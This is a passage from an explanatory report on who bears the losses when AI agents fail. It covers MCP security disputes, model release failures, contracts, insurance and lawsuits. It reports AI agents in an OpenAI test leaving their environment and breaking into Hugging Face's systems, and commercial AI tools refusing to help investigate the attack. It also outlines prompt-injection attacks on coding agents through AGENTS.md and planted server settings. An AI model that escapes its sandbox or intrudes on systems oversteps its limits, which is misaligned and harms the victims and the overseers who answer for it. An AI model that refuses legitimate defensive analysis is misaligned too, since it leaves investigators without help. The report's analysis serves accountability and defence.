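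For local servers, the project relies mainly on the user's consent. Nine months before the dispute became public, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring clients that install a server with one click to show the user the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* repeats this rule and recommends running the server in a sandbox, but states that the local connection is "not inherently vulnerable".

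The rule helps a user who has clicked on a misleading link, but only if the user reads the command. Delimarsky acknowledges that people may approve malicious commands anyway, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. Consent would not have protected LangFlow's owners, because the stranger adding the server would have given the consent.

### What else suppliers rule out

OpenAI received a similar report about Codex, its programming agent. According to practiceoverflow's *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE*, NVIDIA's security testers built a malicious software package that could detect when it was running inside Codex. The package then wrote its own instructions into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, and so influenced every code change the agent proposed. OpenAI also called this expected behaviour.

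The attack works much like poisoned memory. OpenAI's position is defensible, because a malicious package that is already running can alter the code directly. But the file makes the damage harder to find. A programmer who finds and deletes the package may leave the instructions behind, and the harmful changes will appear to come from the agent.

The suppliers of several other programming agents do not count an attack as a vulnerability if the user has approved the change to the agent's settings. OX Security found that planted text could make Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini-CLI, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot propose adding a malicious server to their settings. All four ask for at least one approval before changing the settings file. Google described the problem as a known issue that it had no plans to fix soon. Windsurf, which asked for no approval, was the only one of these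 tools to receive an entry in the register as a result of the research.

The same companies have accepted reports about services on their own servers. Microsoft registered EchoLeak as a vulnerability and fixed it, OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, and Anthropic fixed the leak in Claude's page-reading tool. The victims had approved nothing unusual, and customers could not have fixed these flaws themselves. The reports the companies rejected mostly concerned software on a user's or deployer's computer, where responsibility is easier to dispute.

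User approval is a poor measure of danger if the user cannot tell what the change will do, though it is a convenient way for a company to sort thousands of reports. OX Security says that users of these tools could approve the edit without knowing its contents or purpose. A supplier that excludes a report because the user approved the change should at least have to show that its approval screen displayed the command.

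The *Security Policy* for the Model Context Protocol's reference servers, which is separate from the policy on SDKs, says that Anthropic also pays no rewards for reports of flaws in this sample code. It describes the servers as teaching examples that are not ready for live use. But developers often copy examples, so a flaw in one can spread to products that the policy does not cover.

### The argument over safe defaults

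Suppliers first argue that the SDK receives a command as text and has no way to determine whether a developer wrote it in advance or a stranger just entered it. The same command may start a legitimate server at one company and be an attack on another. Only the deployer knows where the text came from and which servers the business needs.

A stricter default could also fail. OX Security proposed that the SDK block a list of high-risk programs, but its own attack on Flowise showed how weak such a list can be. A list that allowed npx would not stop the attack, but many MCP servers start through npx and would break if it were blocked. OX Security also suggested a setting that developers would have to switch on before running arbitrary commands. This would make the danger visible, but a developer in a hurry could copy the setting from an example without thinking.

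Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises an argument from the security firm ARMO, which compares starting an MCP server to installing any other software package. Programmers run strangers' code this way every day and accept responsibility for choosing it. If a website let visitors install packages on its server, most people would blame the website, not the installer.

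Critics reply that a supplier should design for the mistakes developers actually make. Patch Day Alert asks whether a designer bears any responsibility once the same mistake has appeared in product after product. Flowise's developers knew about the danger, tried to prevent it and still failed. The NSA's guidance partly supports the critics. It says MCP has spread faster than its security has developed, and that safety depends too much on the care of whoever builds each product. But it addresses most of its advice to those builders and the organisations that use their products.

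The critics' claim that a change upstream would be cheaper is uncertain. If 200 affected projects each needed three days to repair the weakness, the total would be 600 working days. Flyingpenguin counts more than 32,000 code repositories that depend on the SDK. If a stricter default required an hour of work on each, the total would be about 4,000 eight-hour days, most of it spent on products that had never been vulnerable. A change upstream is clearly cheaper only if most working products need no changes, or if the losses it prevents are large. Nobody has published an estimate of those losses, and OX Security's report describes demonstrations rather than thefts.

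A less disruptive change would be for the SDK to offer a second way to start a server, in which the developer lists the permitted commands in advance and the user can only pick one by name. This is close to OX Security's first suggestion. Parameterised queries made SQL injection less common in a similar way, although databases still accept raw commands. The SDK could show a warning whenever a product used the old method without a list. After twelve months, the maintainers could decide whether to make the list compulsory.

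That would not have protected every product. An agent that can edit its own list of servers, as Windsurf's could, might add the attacker's command, so the developer would have to prevent the agent from changing the list. But it would have given the developers of LangFlow and Flowise a ready-made safe option, with little inconvenience to anyone else. Anthropic has a good argument against a compulsory filter but a much weaker one against offering this option.

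Until the SDK changes, a deployer can remove most of the risk itself. It can write the commands for its servers into its own code, keep the settings page off the public internet and run each server in a sandbox with only the passwords it needs. The NSA also recommends filtering outgoing traffic so that it reaches only known addresses, and regularly scanning the company's network for MCP servers that staff have installed without telling anyone. The online shop in the hypothetical case could take these steps if it had built its own agent. If it had bought a finished one, it would have to ask the seller who can add a server and what happens when a tool's description changes.

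## What contracts and insurance give a deployer when a model release fails

A deployer can restrict its agent's permissions, check its connectors and question its suppliers, and still lose money because of something the model developer did. It cannot repair the developer's model, and it may not notice when the model changes. How much it can recover depends mainly on the terms it accepted, and the largest developers' standard terms usually limit recovery to a year's fees. Insurance may pay more, but insurers have started to exclude some losses caused by AI.

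### How a release can fail

Some releases have a weakness that customers don't know about. The developer may not know either, or may keep it quiet while preparing a fix, as Microsoft did for about four months with EchoLeak. Other releases perform worse than the version they replace at something a particular customer needs. In OpenAI's tests, for example, indirect injections succeeded more often against GPT-6 Luna than against its predecessor.

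A silent change is harder to notice because the model keeps its name while the developer alters the trained network, a safety classifier or the servers that run the model. Retirement is the planned end of a model, after which customers have to use a successor whether or not it suits them. In a sudden withdrawal, the model becomes unavailable before customers have had time to test a replacement.

GPT-4's behaviour changed between its March and June 2023 versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) gave both versions the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which a person would ignore but which stop a program from running. The model had not necessarily become worse at programming, but a business whose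 software ran the answers automatically would have seen most of them fail.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

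A business whose agent ran on one of the withdrawn models had to move the agent to another model, or switch it off and give the work to people. If the online shop in the hypothetical case received 500 customer emails a day and switched its agent off, its staff would have had 9,500 extra emails to answer. At five minutes each, that would take about 790 hours.

The shop could not have billed Anthropic for those hours. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may suspend access if the law prohibits it from providing the service. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the reason for the suspension ends, but accepts no liability for anything the customer loses in the meantime, including data and profits. Another clause excuses both sides from failures caused by events beyond their reasonable control. But a customer that paid by use owed nothing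 for requests it could not make.

It would be hard to blame Anthropic for obeying an order, but the same clause also lets it suspend a customer if serving that customer would become materially more expensive, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic is better placed than its customers to manage these ordinary business risks, yet it accepts no liability for them either.

### Fixed versions, regression tests and a second supplier

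Many developers let customers request a dated version of a model, which is called pinning, so that they get updates only when they choose to. In June 2023, OpenAI moved customers who had requested simply "gpt-4" to a new version, while those who had requested the March version by its full name kept it. Pinning gives a deployer time to test an update, but only until the developer retires the old version. It also keeps the old version's weaknesses. A shop that had stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol in September would have missed a large improvement in resistance to injection.

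Pinning a model version also does not protect customers from faults in the servers that run it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to one model went to servers set up for a different kind of request. Another fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic had not changed the models, so the faults also affected customers who had pinned a version. The company's own evaluations missed the faults.

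Deployers can look for such problems with regression tests, which are fixed sets of tasks that they rerun whenever something may have changed. A test that runs the model's code would have exposed GPT-4's new formatting on the first day. Small changes in security are much harder to detect. OpenAI reported that attacks succeeded 4.20% of the time against the new Luna and 2.94% against the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a deployer would need about 3,400 independent attack attempts on each model. A large bank could run that many, but a shop would have to rely on the developer's figures.

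The contract may also restrict testing. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* allow a customer to run benchmark tests itself but not to let a third party run them. A customer that publishes its results must include everything needed to repeat the test and must let Google test the customer's own products in return. The ban on third-party testing affects a small business without engineers more than it affects a bank, because the small business would benefit most from hiring an outside tester.

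A second supplier is the best protection against a withdrawal, provided the deployer has prepared the switch. The replacement model will follow the same instructions differently and may use tools differently, so a deployer that first tries it during an emergency could restore service but introduce a series of mistakes. The replacement may also be easier to attack. Renting the same model through another company's cloud offers little protection, since an order against the model would probably apply there too. Using models from two American developers is safer, but the US government can restrict both, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

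The EU's Data Act gives customers in the European Economic Area a legal right to move between cloud suppliers. Google's terms allow 14 days to process the request, 30 days to begin the move and another 30 to carry it out. Google can extend the last stage to as much as seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible. Switching is free, and customers may take their data, settings and applications. This helps a business that is unhappy with its supplier, but switching can take longer than the June withdrawal, which was over in 19 days.

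### What the standard terms promise

The table summarises the three developers' standard business terms. A warranty is a promise about the quality of the service. The Google column relies partly on *Google Cloud Terms* by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms for changes. A language model writes ConductAtlas' summaries, so a customer should check them against the original terms before relying on them.

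| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | Agreement in force since 1 January 2026; service terms updated 13 November 2026 | 17 June 2025 | 12 October 2026 |
| Warranty | Service will match its documentation in all material respects (May 2025 text) | None | None |
| Liability cap | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months | Tied to fees in the previous 12 months |
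| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
| Notice of changes | Notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do | None promised for changes to a model | 12 months before ending a service or an important function |
| Agent's actions | Customer is responsible | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Customer indemnifies Google for breaches involving agents |

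OpenAI's warranty is the only one of its kind in the table and comes from the May 2025 text of its Services Agreement, which the company has since revised. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the current agreement still has the liability cap and the customer's right to leave after a reduction in service. The warranty could help a customer if a documented function stopped working. It would probably not help the victim of a single successful prompt injection, because OpenAI publishes how often such attacks succeed and does not promise that they will fail.

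The indemnities cover the claims that worried businesses when generative AI was new. If a publisher sues a customer because a model's output copied a book, the developer will defend the case and pay the damages. Google Cloud has two such indemnities, one for its training data and one for its models' output. None of the three companies offers a similar indemnity if a customer's agent leaks data, deletes a database or pays a criminal.

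Even the copyright indemnity has exclusions that matter for agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude claims that arise from combining their output with other companies' technology, and agents usually combine the two. OpenAI also does not cover customers that ignored its safety features. Google Cloud (2026) lists the products its extra indemnity covers. For Google's own models, the list includes only generally available versions, so a deployer that tries a preview version does not have that protection.

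Preview and beta releases also carry much less protection in other respects. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. Google limits its liability to the ordinary cap or $25,000, whichever is less, and advises customers not to process personal data with previews. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services under the May 2025 text of its agreement. Google may change or end a preview without notice, so a business should not run its customer service on one.

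Google makes the strongest commitment on notice, at 12 months, but it covers the end of a service or a major function rather than small changes in a model's answers. OpenAI has to tell customers about an update only if it materially reduces what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice. Few businesses could finish proper regression tests in five business days. Leaving might also be expensive, because under the May 2025 text a customer that ends its agreement early must immediately pay the rest of any minimum spend it committed to, unless it is terminating "for cause". It is unclear from the text whether a worse model counts as cause.

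Anthropic's commercial terms require 30 days' notice before the company raises its published prices or ends a contract for its own convenience, but they don't require notice before it changes a model. In its technical documentation, Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is useful in practice, but the contract states that it and the documents it incorporates are the parties' entire understanding, so a customer might struggle to enforce a promise made elsewhere. A new model can also come with new conditions. If Anthropic designates a model as a "Covered Model", it may keep and review a customer's data for safety, even if it had agreed not to retain that data.

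All three sets of terms make the customer responsible for an agent's actions, but OpenAI's are the most explicit. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers decide what access and authority to give Dots (the company's personal agents) and similar features, and are responsible for what these agents do and share on their behalf. Customers must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including reviewing the agent's actions. This is fair when the customer gave a careless instruction, but less fair when an attacker took control of the agent through a hidden sentence in an email, because the customer may have supervised the agent sensibly and had no way to make the model more resistant.

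Google made a smaller change in October 2026. It extended its list of forbidden uses to agents, which customers may not use for purposes such as high-risk activities or avoiding fees. It also required customers to indemnify it for breaches involving agents, so a business whose agent breaks these rules may have to pay for claims against Google as well as its own losses.

Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models through their clouds. In their standard agreements as of 2025, both companies generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over 12 months, and both offered to defend customers against intellectual-property claims over the output of certain AI services. For some products, Microsoft offered this defense only if the customer used specified safeguards. Neither company's indemnity for AI output covered security failures. Amazon also agreed to give 12 months' notice before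 discontinuing an important function of a service. Under its own terms, Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platforms through which other companies sell Claude, so a customer that rents Claude from Amazon has to read both companies' terms.

### What an open-weight licence disclaims

A deployer that downloads a model avoids some of these problems, because nobody else can withdraw, replace or silently change a copy on its own servers. But it receives even fewer promises. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, the model behind four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos*, under a slightly modified version of the MIT licence, a short text that programmers have used for decades. The main change requires very large commercial products to display the model's name.

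The rest of the licence gives permission to use, change and sell the software, then disclaims all warranties and all liability for claims or damages, so it needs no liability cap. It also offers no indemnity, even for copyright claims. These terms are reasonable for free software. If the online shop had run its agent on Kimi K2.5, it would have had no contractual claim against the developer for any of its $2 million loss.

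Many businesses rent open-weight models from a hosting service, and a deployer that does so might have a claim against the host. The hosting contract will have its own warranty and liability cap. The host can repair its servers or add a filter, but it is normally responsible only for its own service, not for how a developer such as Moonshot trained the model.

### The online shop's claim

With a cap equal to its past year's fees of $60,000, the shop could recover at most 3% of its $2 million loss and would bear the other $1.94 million. If it had joined only a month earlier, at the same monthly rate, the cap would be $5,000, even though the same email could have led to the theft of the same 40,000 records. If it switched to a cheaper model and cut its bill by two thirds, the cap would fall to $20,000, but the possible loss would stay the same as long as the agent had the same access.

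The shop would also have to show that the developer owed it anything. Anthropic gives no warranty, so the shop would need another basis for its claim, such as negligence, and the cap applies to negligence too. The developer could fairly point out that the shop had given access to every customer record to an agent that read strangers' emails.

Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, along with other indirect losses, so the shop could not recover sales it lost because customers no longer trusted it. The cost of investigating the leak and notifying customers is more likely to count as a direct loss, though lawyers could dispute that too. OpenAI's May 2025 terms allow claims for indirect losses if OpenAI fails to maintain the security measures it promised, but the cap still applies unless its conduct was grossly negligent or deliberate. That exception would not help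 the shop, because the data left through the shop's own tools and not through a break-in at the developer.

Any dispute would go to private arbitration instead of a court. Anthropic's customers must first try for 45 days to settle informally. American customers must then bring their claims in San Francisco and European customers in Dublin, and they cannot join a class action. A contested case could easily cost a large part of the $60,000 at stake, so most small deployers would probably not bring one.

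The contract could even require the shop to pay the developer. Under OpenAI's May 2025 text, a customer must cover claims by outsiders that relate to the applications it built, and the cap does not limit this. If each of the 40,000 people whose data leaked won $100 from OpenAI, the shop might have to reimburse $4 million. Anthropic's indemnity is somewhat narrower. It covers claims related to a customer's inputs, which arguably include the malicious email because the shop's harness submitted it to the model. But it does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's violation of the law or breach of the agreement.

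A shop that also sells through ChatGPT supplies its product listings under a separate contract. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap OpenAI's liability at $1,000, regardless of the merchant's sales. OpenAI's liability to the same shop could therefore be capped at $60,000 or $1,000, depending on which service caused the loss.

### Why suppliers insist on caps, and what larger customers negotiate

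Developers have a serious argument for these limits, which is that one weakness can cause losses at many customers at once. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers like the shop, each paying $60,000 a year. If one weakness caused a $2 million loss at 1% of them, the losses would total $200 million, a third of the $600 million those customers pay each year. The developer cannot see what each customer has connected to its agent, so it cannot charge careless customers more. If it had to cover all losses, it would have to raise everyone's price, and customers who had limited their agents' access would help pay for the losses of those who hadn't.

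However, this does not justify a cap as low as a year's fees, or the same cap for every kind of failure. A developer knows far more than its customers about how it trained and tested a model, and it could accept more liability for failures in that work than for failures in a customer's set-up. Suppliers of other business software often agree to a higher cap for data breaches than for everything else. With a cap of five times its annual fees, the shop could have recovered $300,000, or 15% of its loss. The developer would still know in advance the most it could owe that customer.

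Businesses that spend enough can ask for such terms. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from an international law firm, suggests negotiating AI-specific warranties, wider indemnities, better protection for the most likely kinds of loss and higher liability caps. It also recommends a right to audit the supplier and to obtain explanations of what an agent did. If a business has no access to logs and the supplier has no duty to help with an investigation, the business may be unable to explain its agent's behaviour to a regulator or prove its claim against the supplier.

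The guide lists losses that a faulty agent is likely to cause and that standard contracts often exclude, including lost profits from a wrongly priced product, fines, damage to a company's reputation and the deletion of a database. PocketOS nearly lost its data permanently through such a deletion. Clifford Chance admits that buyers of ready-made tools may be unable to change the terms, though it expects suppliers to become more generous, as they did when business software moved to the cloud. As a law firm that negotiates contracts, it has some interest in this advice, but the published terms support its description of what contracts exclude.

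Some clauses would cost a developer less than a higher liability cap. A customer could ask for 90 days' notice before the developer retires a version, the right to keep using a pinned version until then, and a warning if the developer learns that the version is much easier to attack than its published results suggested. It could also ask for a refund of its minimum commitment if the developer withdraws a model. These terms would give the customer time to avoid a leak, though they would not compensate for one. A small shop is unlikely to get any of these terms and would do better to limit its agent's access to records, as Clifford Chance also advises for businesses with weak contracts.

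### What insurers exclude

A deployer that cannot recover its loss from a supplier may be able to claim on its insurance. Most American businesses have a general liability policy, which covers claims for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation or copying in an advertisement. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, wrote exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to these policies from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all of these claims if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for the group of wrongs that includes defamation and copying in an advertisement.

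Insurers do not have to use the exclusions, so two shops with the same AI agent may have different cover. Some have written broader ones. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote an exclusion for certain liability policies, including those covering company directors and professional errors. It applies to almost any use of AI by the policyholder.

The general liability exclusions would probably make little difference to the online shop's leak, because those policies usually do not treat electronic data as property and many already exclude data breaches. The exclusions matter more if the agent sends an email that falsely accuses a customer of fraud, or gives wrong instructions for a heater that then starts a fire. A shop that had cover for such claims might lose it at its next renewal.

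### What cyber policies still pay

Cyber insurance is a more likely source of money after a leak. A typical policy pays for investigators, lawyers, letters to the people affected and data restoration. It usually also covers income lost while systems are down and the cost of defending claims over personal information. If the shop had a policy that covered the leak up to $1 million, it would still bear about half its loss. The insurer could then try to recover its payment from the model developer in the shop's place, but the same $60,000 cap would normally apply.

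Whether the policy covers the leak depends on how it defines the event. Many policies refer to a failure of security or to unauthorised access. The shop's agent used access that the shop had deliberately given it, and nobody stole a password or broke into a server, so an insurer might argue that there was no intrusion. The shop would reply that nobody had authorised the attacker to obtain the records, which seems the better argument. Many policies also cover unauthorised disclosure however it happened. A business should settle this with its insurer before it has a claim.

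Insurers commonly cover payments that a criminal tricks an employee into making, often with a lower limit than the rest of the policy. If the wording refers to an employee, the coverage may not apply to a refund that a criminal tricks an AI agent into issuing.

A withdrawal such as the one in June 2026 would be harder still to insure under an ordinary policy. Some policies cover income lost when a supplier's systems fail, usually after a waiting period of several hours. But Anthropic's systems had not failed, and policies often exclude losses caused by government orders. Losses from a model that has become worse may not be covered either, because there has been no attack or outage.

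### New policies for agents

Some insurers have begun to fill these gaps. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition clarified in its policies that a security failure caused by AI counts as a security failure. This removes part of the uncertainty for a business whose agent has leaked data, though it does not create a new kind of insurance.

Other products insure the model's performance. Since 2018, Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold cover for AI that fails to perform as promised. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that covers legal claims against a business whose AI has performed worse than expected. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%. Such a policy could help a deployer harmed by a bad update, while the developer's contract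 and an ordinary cyber policy probably would not.

To make a claim, the deployer would need to know how well its agent worked before the change. If the deployer keeps the results of its regression tests, they could provide this evidence as well as warn of a problem. An insurer will also want to know what happens when the developer replaces the model. If the policy covers only the version that the insurer assessed, an automatic update could end the cover without the deployer noticing.

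The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance with a security standard and audits. How a business's agent performs when tested against the standard affects the insurance the business can buy. This gives the business a financial reason to limit the agent's permissions and fix weaknesses before a loss. Fire insurers have long done something similar by asking for sprinklers. But an audit quickly goes out of date if the model, the tools or the attacks change every few months.

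Developers insist on caps because one failure can harm many customers at once, and insurers face the same problem. Fires in different towns are mostly independent, but a single email could harm a thousand shops that rent the same model. If each shop had a policy with a $1 million limit from the same insurer, the claims could reach $1 billion. The insurer can limit its total payment for losses that originate in a single model. The shops would then receive only part of their cover after the kind of failure they could do least to prevent.

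## In court: from Air Canada's chatbot to California's suit against OpenAI

A liability cap binds only the people who agreed to it. The online shop's 40,000 customers never accepted the model developer's terms, so the $60,000 cap would not stop them from suing the developer for more. They would still need legal grounds to sue, and judges have had little chance to decide what those are. Most rulings so far concern chatbots and screening software. The first suits over AI agents that broke into another company's computers were filed only in the autumn of 2026.

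### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that travellers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt took the trip and claimed in time, but Air Canada refused to pay. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a C$200 voucher.

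Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and argued negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this. Air Canada had denied that it was liable for the chatbot's information. Rivers took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees, and said it would comply.

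The decision's reasoning applies easily to agents, although it does not bind any court and the chatbot could only answer questions. The law firm FKKS expects customers to make a similar argument from apparent authority, the rule that a business is bound by someone it has led outsiders to believe can act for it. If the online shop's agent wrongly promises a customer a full refund, the shop will probably have to pay.

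Rivers did not need to ask who had supplied the chatbot, since Moffatt had dealt only with the airline. He also did not say how much checking would have been enough, because Air Canada gave him almost no evidence of what it had done to keep the chatbot accurate. So the case is a good guide to whom a customer can sue, but it does not help a deployer that wants to pass the loss on to its supplier.

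### Two rulings that reached suppliers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used screening software from Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday, which replied that its customers made the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the main discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. US employment law covers an employer's "agents", in the older legal sense of people who act on someone else's behalf. Mobley had alleged that employers handed Workday a recruiter's traditional work of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, where the employer still chooses. FKKS considers the ruling important because it suggests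 that a supplier can be directly liable alongside the business using its software.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Workday denies that the software discriminated, and no court has found that it did.

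A developer that rents out a general-purpose model is closer to the spreadsheet seller, because the deployer decides what work the model does. A developer that sells a finished agent for hiring or debt collection looks more like Workday. Mobley could also rely on laws that expressly mention agents, while the victims of a data leak may have no such law.

Megan Garcia's case was about product liability. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service and not a product.

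In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for those about the ideas the characters expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

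Of the claims in the two cases, the one against Google is most like a claim against a developer that rents out a model. In general, American law holds a component's maker liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and that caused the product's defect. A developer that only rented the online shop a model that wasn't defective would normally not be liable, but it might be if its engineers had helped design the refund agent. It is unclear whether following a small share of planted instructions makes a model defective, when nobody knows how to build one that follows none.

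Product liability would also help the shop's customers less than it helped Garcia. American courts apply it mainly to injuries and property damage, but the customers lost data and perhaps money. The European Union has changed its rules on both software and data, as the next section explains.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

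Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in it had done nothing to provoke. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to review more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. OpenAI used three million hours of processor time on its own inquiry. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, though some of it may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget.

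A person who did this could face felony charges. In August Forlini said the law was unclear on whether the agents were entities in their own right or an extension of OpenAI. Courts seem unlikely to treat them as entities in their own right. FKKS points out that an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court. The Restatement of Agency, a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. It is harder to determine what people at OpenAI had to know or do before the company became liable.

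### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim. California's computer-crime law lets the owner of a computer sue an intruder for losses, including the cost of checking what the intruder damaged. The owner generally has three years to sue, so Hugging Face could still do so in 2029.

Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead publicly demanded that OpenAI provide the full record of the agents' actions for researchers to study, and $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Delangue has presented the attack as a problem for the whole field rather than one company's failure.

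That is the closest thing to a stated reason. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of a legal nonprofit that did sue, blames unspecified "structural reasons". Hugging Face's business depends on cooperation among AI companies, which may be part of the reason, but this is a guess.

TechSpot also mentions security researchers who disagree with Delangue and blame a badly configured test environment. Their explanation makes the attack sound less historic, but it would be worse for OpenAI in a negligence case, because courts are used to dealing with badly configured computers and may struggle to say what precautions an unprecedented event required.

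### Two suits by outsiders

The victim had not acted, so the first two plaintiffs to sue over the attack in California had to rely on laws that don't require the plaintiff to own the computer that was attacked. Whitmer's organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November.

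| | LASST | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law, relying partly on the computer-crime law | Public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law |
| Own loss | Must show that it lost money or property | Need not show any |
| Conduct to prove | OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused the access, without permission; or its practices were unfair | OpenAI's testing unreasonably interfered with the public's rights; or its practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to mislead |
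| Remedies sought | Injunctions and legal fees | Injunction, an order to end the nuisance, surrender of gains, and penalties |

Neither plaintiff is asking for damages to compensate Hugging Face.

### What LASST has to prove

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce another law that they could not enforce directly, and LASST uses it this way to invoke a computer-crime law meant for computer owners. Private plaintiffs suing under it can get injunctions and sometimes their own money back, but not damages.

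LASST must first show that it lost something itself. It says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and others about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds, because the association's staff had spent roughly 200 hours responding to a policy of Aetna's. But the court did not count time spent preparing the lawsuit. LASST is a litigation group that gave three briefings, so OpenAI will probably examine those hours closely.

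The word "knowingly" is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI can reply that nobody there told the agents to enter Hugging Face or knew that they had. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects.

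LASST's best evidence concerns the days before the attack. It alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the safety classifiers it uses in released products, took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents began targeting Hugging Face on 10 July. If the allegations are true, OpenAI already knew by then that its agents had misbehaved. LASST would still have to persuade the court that someone at the company knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that the agents would enter computers belonging to others.

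LASST also quotes the agents' reasoning, including passages in which they called their conduct "out of scope and unethical". Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but if an AI agent is only an instrument, it has no knowledge to attribute. The quotations are good evidence that the agents were dangerous, but they are evidence of what OpenAI knew only if somebody there read the reasoning in time.

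The unfairness claim avoids this difficulty. LASST argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to make other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, even if nobody at the company knew about Hugging Face. California's courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. Under that test, OpenAI could argue that testing dangerous abilities before release protects the public.

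A win for LASST might not change much. It wants an order that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, including through its agents. OpenAI says it did not know about the July attack while it was happening, so such an order might not have prevented the attack. An order requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests and have a person watch the logs would do more. LASST also asks the court to ban unfair practices, and Whitmer hopes an injunction will push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

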